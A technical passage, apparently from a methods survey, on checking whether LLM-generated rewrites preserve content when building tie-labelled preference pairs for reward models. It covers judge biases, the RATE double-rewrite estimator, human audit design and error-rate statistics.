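A better test includes plenty of faulty rewrites. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) combines edits that should reverse a judge's verdict with changes to layout and wording that shouldn't. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) lists useful errors to plant, including changed dates and numbers, reversed relations, altered causes and negations. It also checks that each planted error changes the answer, which is necessary because a model usually plants the errors.

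*perturber* (2026), a service that rewords questions to test models, includes a small test of this kind. Its judge marked 67% of the edits meant to preserve meaning as equivalent to the original, and 15% of the edits meant to change it. The judge was clearly responding to content, but a false-accept rate near 15% would be high for preference data. The judge rejected about a third of the edits meant to preserve meaning, and either the rewriter or the judge could have been wrong in those cases.

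The size of the judge may matter less for short answers. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) compared judges with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters and found a 1.4% average difference in accuracy. The smaller judge more often rejected correct answers with unusual wording. In a rewriting pipeline, this error would remove the rewrites that change the wording most and keep the near-copies.

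### Leniency and order

A prompt that excuses minor differences leaves the judge to decide what is minor. In the steerability study, the judge had to decide whether two texts could possibly describe the same event or story, and was told that they may vary drastically in style. The ibuprofen rewrite would easily pass. The researchers wanted to catch only rewrites that had lost the subject altogether, and a person reviewed every "no" verdict and 16 of the "yes" verdicts. If such verdicts were used to label ties, most of the dangerous errors would be among the "yes" verdicts that nobody reviewed.

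A judge's prompt should name the differences that count, as the sample rubric does, because removing a lenient instruction isn't enough. Fox and colleagues had a judge in commercial use whose prompt said that omissions were not errors. Deleting that line lowered the share of omissions the judge caught from 16.4% to 13.1%. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised the share to 25.6%, with no increase in false alarms.

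Stricter wording can also make a judge reject more texts of every kind without making it better at telling faulty texts from sound ones. On a set of medical texts labelled by physicians, adding a request to check completeness raised the share of errors caught from 87.8% to 96.8%, but it also raised the false alarm rate from 52.8% to 72.9%.

A judge may also give a different verdict when the order of the two texts is swapped. The remedy is to label them A and B, run both orders and accept the rewrite only if it passes both times. Randomising the order, as the steerability study does, prevents a consistent bias across the data but doesn't correct the verdict on any one pair.

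Swapping the order of the texts doesn't correct for where the error falls within them. In experiments by Aksoy and colleagues, GPT-4o and Gemma 4 penalised a change up to 5 or 6 points more in the first half of a passage than in the second, while the other judges' penalties differed by at most about one point between halves. Checking sentence by sentence should reduce this problem. Putting the instructions before the texts also helps. When Fu and colleagues moved the instructions to the end, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on poems fell from 78.8% to 66.1%.

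### Judges that share the rewriter's mistakes

If the same model writes and judges a rewrite, it can miss errors caused by its own misreading. A model that reads "no more than 1,200 mg" as a recommended dose will put that error in the rewrite and then fail to detect it. Silent repairs are especially likely to go undetected, because the judge has the same factual knowledge as the rewriter. A judge may also favour text in its own style or that of a related model, though this should matter more when it compares quality than when it lists differences.

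The usual remedy is to use a judge from a different model family from the rewriter's, preferably a stronger model. *perturber* does this. It also takes three samples per pair, but at a temperature of zero, so the samples are nearly identical and the extra votes add little.

Judges from different model families can make the same mistakes. Fox and colleagues repeated two of their tests with a Gemini model in place of a GPT model, and it too was much better at finding added or altered facts (0.95 and 0.96) than removed ones (0.55 and 0.68). Judges can also agree with each other without agreeing closely with people. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges rated legal reasoning for comprehensiveness. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the human annotators, and each judge correlated only weakly with the human average (0.16 to 0.33).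 That average is unreliable because the annotators agreed so little, so the weak correlations don't prove that the judges were wrong.

Combining a judge with a different kind of check is probably safer than adding a second judge. For example, a program that compares numbers will catch a changed date regardless of what the models know about history.

### Same content and equally good

A tie label means that the two responses are equally good, but asking a judge whether they are, instead of comparing their content, brings back the style bias that the pairs are meant to remove.

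The filter would do the most harm where style most affects the judge's verdict. If the judge strongly favors lists, it will rate a list above the original paragraph even when the content is the same, and the filter will reject the pair. The accepted pairs will therefore mostly contain style changes that don't affect the verdict. The filter may also accept a pair whose content differs, if a list that omits a warning gains as much for its format as it loses for the omission.

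*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) tests judges on research ideas written in different styles. Two people read 320 pairs and separately assessed whether the scientific substance had survived, whether the quality seemed the same, and whether the differences were mainly stylistic. A pair may pass on substance but fail on quality because readers dislike the style. If a rewrite loses a fact without seeming worse to the rater, the pair may pass on quality but fail on substance.

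Judging quality is more appropriate when the rewrite is meant to be the rejected response. He et al. need to know only that the chosen response is still better than the rewrite, which an equivalence judge can't establish.

### Fidelity checks in pretraining data

Developers also rewrite pretraining text to get more use out of good sources without repeating them word for word. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on an open-weight model, describes an initial quality control step that compares the meaning of each rephrased passage with that of its source. The report's section on rephrasing gives no method, threshold or rejection rate for this check, so it offers little guidance on checking preference pairs.

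In *MAGA*, Hao, Shen and Li (2025) of ByteDance rewrote web documents for different genres and audiences. A judge graded samples of the rewrites from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counted as acceptable. The judge's prompt allows a rewrite to omit information, add new information and change the focus, but lowers the score if the rewrite no longer seems to come from the original. More than 92% of the rewrites passed, but a rewrite that left out an important detail could presumably pass too.

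This leniency was deliberate. Hao and colleagues also trained a strict rewriter and a relaxed one. The judge scored 60.2% of the relaxed rewriter's output at 1 or 2, and models trained on that output did much worse. The strict rewriter's output improved benchmark results, but later in training it showed some of the same problems as repeated data. A document that has lost one fact can still be very useful for pretraining, but the same loss can make the label wrong in a pair labeled as a tie, so a developer should not reuse the threshold there.

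Other filters in these pipelines don't check fidelity. *Where Does the Signal Live?* removes output in the wrong language or with abnormal repetition. *MAGA* also removes frequent patterns such as "Please note that", which often introduces a warning in a chatbot's answer.

### Selecting the best and rejecting the bad

A developer with several candidate rewrites can use a judge to reject the faulty ones or to select the one with the highest score. If every candidate is faulty, rejection can correctly leave none, but selection still returns one.

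Choosing the candidate with the highest score also favours the judge's mistakes. Suppose eight candidates are equally faithful, and each score is the true value plus a random error. The winner is then the candidate with the largest positive error, and if the errors are normally distributed, its score will be on average 1.42 standard deviations too high. Systematic errors are worse because they favour the same type of fault each time. A judge that overlooks omissions will often prefer a rewrite that copies most of the original and drops one condition. It is safer to reject the candidates that fail the check, then choose among the rest at random or take the one that best shows the target attribute.

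Regenerating until a rewrite passes causes a similar problem. In a hypothetical example, the judge accepts 90% of sound rewrites and 10% of faulty ones. For nine responses in ten, 5% of the rewrites are faulty. The remaining responses are hard to rewrite, and 90% of their rewrites are faulty.

| | One attempt per response | Regenerate until one passes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of accepted rewrites from hard responses | 2.3% | 10% |
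| Share of accepted rewrites that are faulty | 1.7% | 5.5% |

The judge is equally accurate in both columns. Regeneration triples the residual error rate because it forces the hard responses into the data, and half of the accepted rewrites of those responses are faulty. A limit of two or three attempts would keep most of the hard responses out. Another safeguard is to add a final judge and discard every response it rejects, without another attempt.

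Asking the same judge about the same pair several times averages out random variation in its verdicts, but it can't remove errors the judge makes consistently. This is probably why eight votes helped so little with omissions.

The developer can also overfit the judge's prompt to a small test set. Fox and colleagues used an automatic optimiser to rewrite the prompt for checking individual facts. The best version gained 5.2 percentage points on the 20 consultations used to select it, then scored 2.3 points below the original prompt on 47 new ones.

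## Rewriting twice to expose the rewriter's side effects

Some of a rewriter's side effects rightly pass every content check because they change no claims. If GPT-4o corrects the spelling while making a review more cheerful, the original and the rewrite differ in spelling as well as tone, and a reward model may respond to either. Reber and colleagues designed RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) for this problem. It rewrites each text a second time, back towards its original style, and compares the two rewrites. Building training pairs this way is a different and more demanding task than measuring what a reward model responds to.

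### The effect and the error

Suppose a developer wants to know how much a reward model's score depends on some attribute W, such as a positive tone. W is 1 if a response has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. The quantity to estimate is the average treatment effect:

ATE = average of [R(x, y(1)) − R(x, y(0))]

R is the reward model's score, x is the prompt, and y(1) and y(0) are versions of one response that are identical except that only y(1) has the attribute.

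Real data contain only one of the two versions of each response. A naive estimate, the average score of responses with the attribute minus the average score of those without it, also includes the effects of other differences between the two groups. If the negative reviews in a dataset have more typos, for example, the estimate includes the typos' effect on the score.

A rewriter can supply the missing version, but only roughly. Let Re(y, w) be a rewrite of y that sets the attribute to w. The rewrite error is:

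ε_w = R(x, Re(y, w)) − R(x, y(w))

Nobody can measure this error directly, because y(w) is the perfect rewrite that the developer doesn't have. RATE puts a similar error on both sides of the comparison instead, so that the errors can cancel:

| Original response | Comparison with one rewrite | RATE |
|---|---|---|
| Has the attribute | R(y) − R(Re(y, 0)) | R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) |
| Lacks the attribute | R(Re(y, 1)) − R(y) | R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) |

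Each cell is a score with the attribute minus a score without it. Averaging the last column over all responses estimates the average treatment effect (ATE). The averages for the two rows can differ a lot, so only the second row is relevant to a developer who only adds jargon to plain answers.

### A review full of typos

To test RATE, Reber and colleagues needed an attribute that wouldn't affect any sensible reward model's scores, and chose whether a film review starts with a vowel. They then added typos only to the reviews that did. One of these begins "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr".

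| Version | Starts with a vowel? | Typos? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ("It wsa great...") | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite ("Great to see...") | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite ("It was great...") | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if initial vowels lowered the reward model's score. Comparing the two rewrites gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, which is correct.

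The corrections don't have to be complete. In another sample, GPT-4o fixed only the typos in the first sentence of the review and left the rest garbled in both rewrites. With one rewrite the estimate is −0.0098 (on a different reward model's scale), and with two it is 0.0002.

The naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as the researchers added more typos, while RATE stayed near zero. This happened because only one kind of review had typos. If both kinds had been equally misspelt, the corrections would have raised the consonant version's score when rewriting in one direction and the vowel version's score in the other. In a balanced dataset, those errors would have cancelled even with single rewrites. A developer who can make only one rewrite per response can get the same cancellation by rewriting equal numbers of responses in each direction, provided that the side effects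 are the same both ways.

### Two assumptions

Reber and colleagues divide a response's features into the target attribute W, features Z that rewriting never changes (such as the language), and features ξ that it might change (such as spelling). They make two assumptions.

The first is that side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite:

Re(Y(W, Z, ξ), 1 − W) has the same distribution as Y(1 − W, Z, ξ̃), with ξ̃ ~ P_Re

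Here P_Re is the distribution of side features that the rewriter produces, and it is the same for both values of W. For example, GPT-4o must be as likely to fix typos when it makes a review more negative as when it makes one more positive.

The second is that side effects add to the score without interacting with the attribute:

R(X, Y(W, Z, ξ)) = R₁(X, W, Z) + R₂(X, ξ)

A typo must cost the same in a cheerful review as in a gloomy one.

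For a response that starts with the attribute, let ξ₁ and ξ₂ be the side features after the first and second rewrites. The expected difference is then:

[R₁(x, 1, z) + E R₂(x, ξ₂)] − [R₁(x, 0, z) + E R₂(x, ξ₁)] = R₁(x, 1, z) − R₁(x, 0, z)

The terms in R₂ cancel because ξ₁ and ξ₂ come from the same distribution, leaving only the effect of the attribute. Reber and colleagues present the assumptions as sufficient to prove that imperfect rewrites can sometimes give a correct estimate.

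The first assumption also requires the second rewrite's side features to be a fresh draw that doesn't depend on the text it started from. Corrected typos fit this well, since the text is clean after one pass and still clean after two. Omissions don't fit, because they accumulate. If each pass drops a warning 10% of the time and never restores one, the warning is missing from 10% of first rewrites and 19% of second rewrites. That gap of 9 percentage points is hardly better than the 10 points between the original and the first rewrite.

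A second rewrite probably changes a text less than the first, but it still isn't neutral. The models Perrone and Romano tested changed their own writing less than human writing, but still shortened it. The models had written those texts from scratch, so the result is only a rough guide to what happens when a model rewrites a rewrite.

### Where shortening and lengthening go wrong

Length is a natural attribute to study with RATE, but the method's assumptions look weakest for it. Lengthening a response tends to add details and shortening it tends to remove them, so the side effects depend on the direction of the rewrite.

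Here is an invented case. A reward model gives half a point for each useful detail and nothing for length itself. A short answer has four details. The rewriter adds two when it lengthens the answer, then removes three when it shortens the result. The true effect of length is zero, but the estimates are:

- One rewrite: 0.5 × (6 − 4) = 1.0
- Two rewrites: 0.5 × (6 − 3) = 1.5

The second rewrite makes the estimate worse. The value 1.5 would be less wrong if length were defined to include the details that usually come with it, but that definition doesn't help a developer who wants the reward model to ignore length and still reward details.

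The second assumption is doubtful here too, because leaving out an exception may matter much more in a page of careful advice than in a one-line answer.

The choice of comparison can reverse the apparent effect of length, as in a published sample about why shaking one's limbs feels good after a stretch. The original scored 0.1134, a longer rewrite 0.1267 and a shortened rewrite of that 0.1377. Comparing the original with the long version suggests that length raises the score by 0.013, but comparing the two rewrites suggests that length lowers it by 0.011. A single sample can't settle which is right, but the two rewrites also differ in a claim. The long version, like the original, calls the urge to shake the "stretch reflex", whereas the shortened version says that the reflex causes the shaking.

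### Results with other attributes and models

Reber and colleagues also tested the effect of length in a case where the true effect should be close to zero. They replaced the reward model with a classifier that judges whether a film review is positive, because a review's length should barely affect that judgment. They then resampled the reviews so that length and sentiment went from unrelated to perfectly correlated. The naive estimate changed with the correlation. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted downwards, while RATE stayed near zero throughout.

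This is a good test of whether RATE resists a correlation in the data. It tests the problem of missing details only weakly, because most missing details wouldn't change a sentiment classifier's score, though they might change a reward model's.

In a third test, the researchers estimated the effect of helpfulness while increasing its correlation with complexity. The true effect is unknown, but it shouldn't change with the mix of examples. The naive estimate rose, while the estimates from rewriting stayed nearly constant, and two rewrites gave somewhat steadier estimates than one. This test can't detect an error that stays the same across mixes.

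On several leading reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. The company NCSOFT built one of these models to try to correct biases in an earlier model, including its bias towards length. RATE's estimates suggest that the improvement on length was smaller than it looked, and that the newer model may penalise complexity. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation.

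It is reasonable to conclude that naive comparisons overstate the bias. The stronger claim needs more evidence because it relies on RATE for the attribute that least fits the method's assumptions. If lengthening mostly added useful details, RATE would overstate the effect of length, so a low estimate would be even more convincing. But RATE would understate the effect if lengthening mostly added padding that the model penalizes.

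At roughly $60 for 25,000 reviews rewritten twice, cost is not much of an obstacle to trying any of this.

### Round trips as a test of the rewriter

RATE's second rewrite can also reveal whether a rewriter has side effects. If the rewriter changed only the sentiment, changing it back should restore the original scores. When Reber and colleagues tried this on chatbot dialogues, the distribution of scores after both rewrites was visibly different from the original, so GPT-4o, the rewriter, must have changed something else. The test can reveal this without anyone having to list the possible changes in advance.

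Scores that do return to their starting value are much weaker evidence. One review in the paper's samples praises a film's acting but calls the plot a jumble and "master of none". GPT-4o made the review negative and then positive again, and by the end the jumble had become "a masterful blend of narratives". The score went from 0.1127 to 0.0898 and back to 0.1131, almost its starting value, although a mixed review had become a rave. In another sample all three versions scored exactly 0.15391, most likely because the rewriter returned the text unchanged, and unchanged text passes every round-trip test.

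It is better to compare the content itself with the original, as *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* does. Its appendix describes the limits of such tests. A bad result doesn't show whether the edit or its reversal failed. A good result may come from a half-finished edit that was easy to undo, and a model judge found that 16.7% of the editing steps were only partly carried out. The method also assumes that errors from the first step survive the second, so it would miss errors that cancel out, though this should be rare.

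The same appendix excludes deletions and open-ended requests such as "improve the writing style", because there is no single correct way to reverse them. This rules out much style rewriting. A model given only the shortened ibuprofen answer has no evidence that the original had a limit of 1,200 mg. For some edits, the benchmark has the model save the lost information in a separate file. In a style pipeline, that would let the second rewrite restore the limit, but the first rewrite would still lack it.

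A rewriter's habits can also make a text resemble the original after a round trip. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) describes 15 rounds of successive paraphrasing in which each new version resembled the one from two steps earlier. The pattern held across models, prompts and text lengths. A model that alternates between two phrasings will appear to restore a text even if the first rewrite lost some of its content.

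### Training pairs made of two rewrites

A developer can make a preference pair from the first and second rewrites and label it a tie. Both texts then have corrected spelling and the rewriter's general style, so the reward model is less likely to learn that one side sounds like GPT-4o. Bharadwaj and colleagues use such pairs only for testing, so GPT-4o's side effects appear only in the rejected responses of their training data.

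But each training pair has its own label, so errors that cancel in an average over many pairs still affect individual labels. Suppose one pair favours the longer text because the shorter one lacks a warning, and another favours the shorter text because the longer one lacks a warning. The two errors cancel in the average, but both pairs are wrongly labelled as ties.

A different problem is that content lost in the first rewrite will usually be missing from the second as well. In a sample on helpfulness, the user asked for hit songs from the early 2000s and the original response named five. The less helpful rewrite was "Here are some songs from the 2000s." Asked to make that more helpful, GPT-4o added "Of course!" and suggested that the user might enjoy exploring the songs, but named none. The original scored 0.102, the first rewrite 0.059 and the second 0.068. The effect of helpfulness is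 therefore 0.043 with one rewrite but 0.009 with two, because the second rewrite didn't restore the song titles.

An equivalence judge could fairly pass the last two texts as a pair, since neither has any songs in it and a tie label would be close to true. The loss is harmless there because the label concerns only those two texts, but it matters when a label comes from the original. If the second rewrite replaced the original in a comparison the original had won, the inherited win would probably be false.

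The content check therefore has to follow the label:

| Pair | Label | Texts to compare |
|---|---|---|
| First rewrite and second rewrite | Tie | The two rewrites with each other |
| Original and either rewrite | Tie | That rewrite with the original |
| Either rewrite and a different response | Inherited from the original | That rewrite with the original |

Even otherwise harmless losses matter if they are common, because a reward model that learns to ignore style only on answers without warnings or exceptions may not ignore it on answers that include them.

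### Other ways to allow for side effects

Some recent work still compares the original with a single rewrite. Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, adjust the combined scores of a panel of model judges. They measure how each judge's score changes when a rewrite alters the formatting, wordiness or similar features, then reduce the panel's sensitivity to those changes. The method beat the earlier ones on 11 of 12 datasets. It does little harm if the rewrite also corrects typos, since the panel should probably ignore those too. But if the rewrite loses content, the method would treat a justified drop in score as bias. Programmatic checks remove some faulty rewrites, but collecting more pairs doesn't reduce the systematic part of the paper's error bound.

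In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) use an ordinary paraphrase as the baseline for a targeted edit. A language model changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and 14.1% of the time when they only paraphrased a sentence. Most of the apparent sensitivity to gender may therefore be sensitivity to any edit. To keep the comparison fair, the paraphrase changes about the same share of the text as the targeted edit. With this baseline, only 5 of 120 tests from an earlier medical study remained significant, but the method still found gender bias in a task about guessing people's occupations.

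A developer could build preference pairs on the same principle, by making a restyled version and a plain paraphrase separately from the same original. Each version goes through the rewriter only once, so omissions don't accumulate in one of them. The next table covers the earlier example of a rewriter that drops a warning 10% of the time, assuming that its omissions are independent and that it never restores a warning.

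| Pair | Average gap in warnings kept | Pairs in which only one text has the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Original and rewrite | 10 points | 10% |
| First rewrite and second rewrite | 9 points | 9% |
| Restyled version and separate paraphrase | 0 points | 18% |

The last method removes the average error but produces twice as many false ties as the second. It would be the best of the three for measuring a reward model's bias. For training, the developer would still have to compare the two texts in every pair and discard the pairs that don't match. The real rate of false ties should be below 18%, since both versions will tend to lose the details that are easiest to cut. However, shortening may also drop warnings more often than a plain paraphrase does, which would bring back the average error.

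## Human spot audits and the errors that remain

No automatic check shows how many faulty rewrites it has accepted. To find out, a developer needs people to read a sample of the accepted pairs and count those with substantive changes. This gives an estimate of the residual error rate, the share of accepted rewrites that are still faulty. The estimate is accurate only if readers notice the changes, and they miss a good many.

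### Designing the audit

The developer should draw the sample at random from the pairs that will go into training, after all filtering and selection. If the pipeline keeps the pairs with the largest score gaps, for example, faulty pairs may be more common among them than in the earlier pool, and an audit of that pool would then underestimate the error rate in the training data.

A second random sample should come from the rejected rewrites, because an automatic verifier can flag errors that aren't there. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), a verifier flagged 606 apparent errors in answers about heart disease, but an audit found that only 284 were real. Another 235 were the verifier's mistakes, and the remaining 87 came from differences between sources or versions.

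Each reader can follow the same steps:

1. Read the prompt and the two responses, labelled A and B in random order, without knowing which is the original.
2. Quote every difference in content, or write "none".
3. Only then decide whether any difference could change which response is better.

Readers who know which text is the original may assume it is correct and overlook an error that the rewrite silently fixed. They also need to see the prompt, because it determines which differences matter. In an example from *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), a question asked which two terms describe weather, and a model paraphrased the option "wind direction and amount of erosion" as "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows". The meaning was the same, but both annotators objected because the question had asked for terms.

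Instructions for readers should name the changes to look for. The instructions in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) list flipped negations, changed numbers and names, reversed comparisons, swapped subjects and objects, and changes of modality, such as "may" becoming "must". They also include a rule against rejecting a paraphrase for its wording or style.

Steps 2 and 3 are separate because people can agree that a text has changed and disagree about whether it matters. *RadMatch* (2026) planted errors in radiology reports, all intended to be clinically significant. Radiologists who didn't know the errors' locations judged 71% of the invented findings insignificant. A written severity scale probably helps. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of clinical details, their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.18 without a written rubric and 0.66 with one,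 though the models and most of the items also differed between the two tests.

At least two people should read each pair independently, with a third to settle disagreements. Showing the second reader the first one's notes is risky. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) found that a second pass over marked translation errors improved agreement, but the second annotators also kept more of the deliberately false marks than the researchers had expected. The developer should report agreement as both kappa and a raw percentage, calculated before the third reader settles any disagreements.

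The sample should also include pairs with planted errors and pairs with none, so that the developer can measure the readers' accuracy. In *RadMatch*, radiologists logged only three errors in 32 readings of reports with nothing planted.

### How many changes readers notice

*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest evidence that a single careful reading isn't enough. The researchers took 500 summaries that human annotators had already labelled consistent with their sources. A language model suggested possible errors, and people who reviewed the suggestions found at least one error in 128 of the summaries. Across the whole dataset, this procedure raised the number of known errors by 31%. Two readers agreed on 88% of the 150 examples both reviewed, but the researchers had already removed 181 examples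 they couldn't decide.

Expertise makes a large difference in specialised text. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, gave 100 reports with 120 real errors, and 100 reports without errors, to two readers from each of four groups:

| Readers | Errors found | Omissions found | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
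| Senior radiologists | 78% | 75% | 0% |
| Junior radiologists | 80% | 72% | 1% |
| Other physicians | 66% | 59% | 13% |
| Non-physicians | 38% | 20% | 17% |

One junior radiologist found 56% of the omissions and the other found 88%, which is a good argument for a second reader. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an older test with planted errors, in which senior radiologists found 89.3%.

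These readers saw one text and had to notice that something in it was wrong. Comparing a rewrite with its original should be easier, since anyone can see that 400 mg has become 40 mg. Experts are needed to judge whether a change matters, as when a rewriter replaces a medical or legal term with an everyday word. Careful general readers should be enough for a prompt about boiling eggs.

Careful readers can be hard to recruit. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of crowd workers passed the attention checks. Experts examined a sample of the passages that workers had marked as errors and found no error in slightly over half. The researchers suspect that workers marked a statement as wrong when they couldn't quickly find it in a long source. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) reports that 26 of 100 annotations of research papers were still wrong after passing ordinary quality control.

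People may still complement model judges well, since model judges are weak at finding omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other errors. It is sensible to have people read first without help, then show them a model's list of suspected differences and let them revise their judgments.

### What a sample can show

If readers find no errors in a random sample of n pairs, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is the rate at which a sample that clean would occur only 5% of the time:

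upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

No errors in 300 pairs gives an upper bound of about 1%, and none in 50 gives about 6%. The bound rises quickly once readers find a few errors:

| Pairs read | No errors | 1 error | 3 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% | 14.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

The size of the full dataset hardly affects the bound a spot audit can place on the error rate, unless the sample is a large part of the dataset. But a bound of 1% on 100,000 pairs still allows for about 1,000 faulty ones.

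These figures hold only if readers catch every error. If they catch 78%, the bound for a clean sample of 300 rises from 1.0% to 1.3%, and if they catch 38%, it rises to 2.6%. The pairs must also be independent. Five rewrites of one difficult response may all lose the same condition, so the developer should sample one rewrite per response or treat the group as a unit.

Errors are often concentrated in a few kinds of pair, such as lengthened answers or medical prompts. A developer can sample more heavily from these risky strata and then weight each stratum's error rate by its share of the data:

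overall rate = Σ (share of accepted pairs in stratum × error rate in stratum)

For example, 10% of the accepted pairs might be medical. If readers find 12 errors in 200 medical pairs (6%) and one in 100 others (1%), the correct estimate of the overall error rate is 0.1 × 6% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.5%. The raw rate, 13 in 300 (4.3%), is too high because medical pairs are overrepresented in the sample.

Oversampling can make the overall estimate less precise. Here its standard error is about 0.9 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for an ordinary random sample of 300, because only 100 readings cover the 90% of the data that isn't medical. But the estimate for medical pairs is much better, since an ordinary sample would have included only about 30 of them.

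### What a filter leaves behind

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 rewrites, 10% have substantive changes. A check catches 80% of these and wrongly rejects 5% of the rest.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Rejected | 800 | 450 | 1,250 |
| Accepted | 200 | 8,550 | 8,750 |

The residual error rate is 200/8,750, or 2.3%. The check rarely rejects a sound rewrite, but sound rewrites are so much more common than unsound ones that they make up more than a third of the rejections.

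The next table varies the starting error rate and the share of faulty rewrites that the check catches. We still assume that the check wrongly rejects 5% of sound rewrites.

| Faulty before the check | Catches 50% | Catches 80% | Catches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 5.5% | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 11.6% | 5.0% | 1.3% |

Halving the rewriter's error rate from 10% to 5% reduces the remaining errors about as much as raising the check's catch rate from 80% to 90%. Improving the rewriter or its instructions is therefore as valuable as improving the check, and it doesn't discard sound pairs.

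A catch rate for one kind of error may not apply to another. Fox and colleagues tested a fact-by-fact pipeline on clinical notes, and it caught 24.6% of omissions with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. If all the faults in the example were omissions and the check did only as well as that pipeline, 7.9% of the accepted rewrites would still be faulty.

### Correcting for the checker's mistakes

A developer can also estimate the error rate in a batch that nobody has read, using the check's verdicts and its known accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of faulty rewrites that the check rejects, and specificity is the share of sound rewrites that it accepts. If f is the share of all rewrites that it rejects, a formula published by Rogan and Gladen in 1978 gives:

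true error rate = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the filter example, f is 12.5%, so the estimated error rate before filtering is (0.125 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.10. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the same correction in terms of true and false positive rates.

Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimated from human-labelled pairs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in these estimates. In the filter example, a simple version of this interval runs from about 6% to 14% when sensitivity is measured on 50 faulty rewrites and specificity on 200 sound ones. Most of the uncertainty comes from specificity, because nine in ten rewrites are sound and a small error in the estimated false-rejection rate affects all of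 them. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with a small pilot, then collecting more labels of whichever kind would narrow the interval most.

Sensitivity matters more for the residual error rate. If the check caught 40 of 50 faulty rewrites, its true sensitivity could easily be from 67% to 89%, which would put the residual rate from 4.6% down to 1.1%. Reading a sample of accepted pairs is the better way to measure the residual rate.

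The correction works badly for weak checks because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which magnifies any error in the numerator. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when this divisor is small. The divisor is 0.75 in the filter example, so an error of one percentage point in f shifts the estimate by 1.3 points. For the clinical pipeline it is 0.22, and the same error shifts the estimate by 4.6 points.

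*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of customer transactions handled by AI agents, describes an extreme case in which a weak judge reported no failures. The formula then has nothing to scale up, and only human labels can bound the true failure rate.

It also assumes that the check is equally accurate on the labelled pairs and the new batch. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) acknowledges this assumption when it applies accuracy figures from 164 labelled pairs of review comments to 65,704 pairs. For rewrites, the assumption is likely to fail if the developer changes the rewriter or measures sensitivity on planted errors that are more obvious than natural ones.

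### Combining checks

Running the cheap checks first saves money, but it doesn't change which rewrites survive if each one must pass every check. The savings come only from the rewrites that the cheap checks reject. If a number comparison rejects 5% of rewrites, the model judge that follows runs on 5% fewer.

Adding checks reduces errors much less than multiplying their miss rates suggests, because some faults are hard for every check to catch. If two checks each miss 20% of faulty rewrites and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Suppose instead that, of 1,000 faulty rewrites, 800 are easy and each check catches 95% of them, while 200 are hard and each check catches 20%. Each check still catches 80% overall.

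| Checks, all of which must pass | Residual rate if misses are independent | Residual rate with shared blind spots | Sound rewrites lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2.3% | 2.3% | 450 |
| Two | 0.5% | 1.6% | 878 |
| Three | 0.1% | 1.3% | 1,284 |

The third check removes few of the remaining faults and discards another 406 sound rewrites. A different kind of check, such as running the code or asking a person, would be more useful.

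People can also miss the same errors as models. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes a system for transcribing historical documents in which people review the places where two models disagree. In the surname "Douvillé", the accent was printed so faintly that both models missed it, so the reviewer had no disagreement to investigate and accepted the error. An ambiguous response could similarly lead the rewriter, the judge and the auditor to the same misreading.

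### Setting thresholds

A developer should set a threshold using labelled rewrites from the same pipeline, including plenty of faulty ones. *CARE* (2026), a method for checking medical summaries, uses a rule that can be adapted for this. With n labelled rewrites in their natural proportions, the developer chooses the loosest threshold at which the number of faulty rewrites accepted, k, satisfies:

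(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target rate

With 300 labelled rewrites and a target of 2%, k can be at most 5. The guarantee holds on average over repeated samples, and it limits faulty accepted rewrites as a share of all rewrites, not of the accepted ones. If the check accepts only half of the rewrites, a 2% limit allows up to 4% of the accepted rewrites to be faulty.

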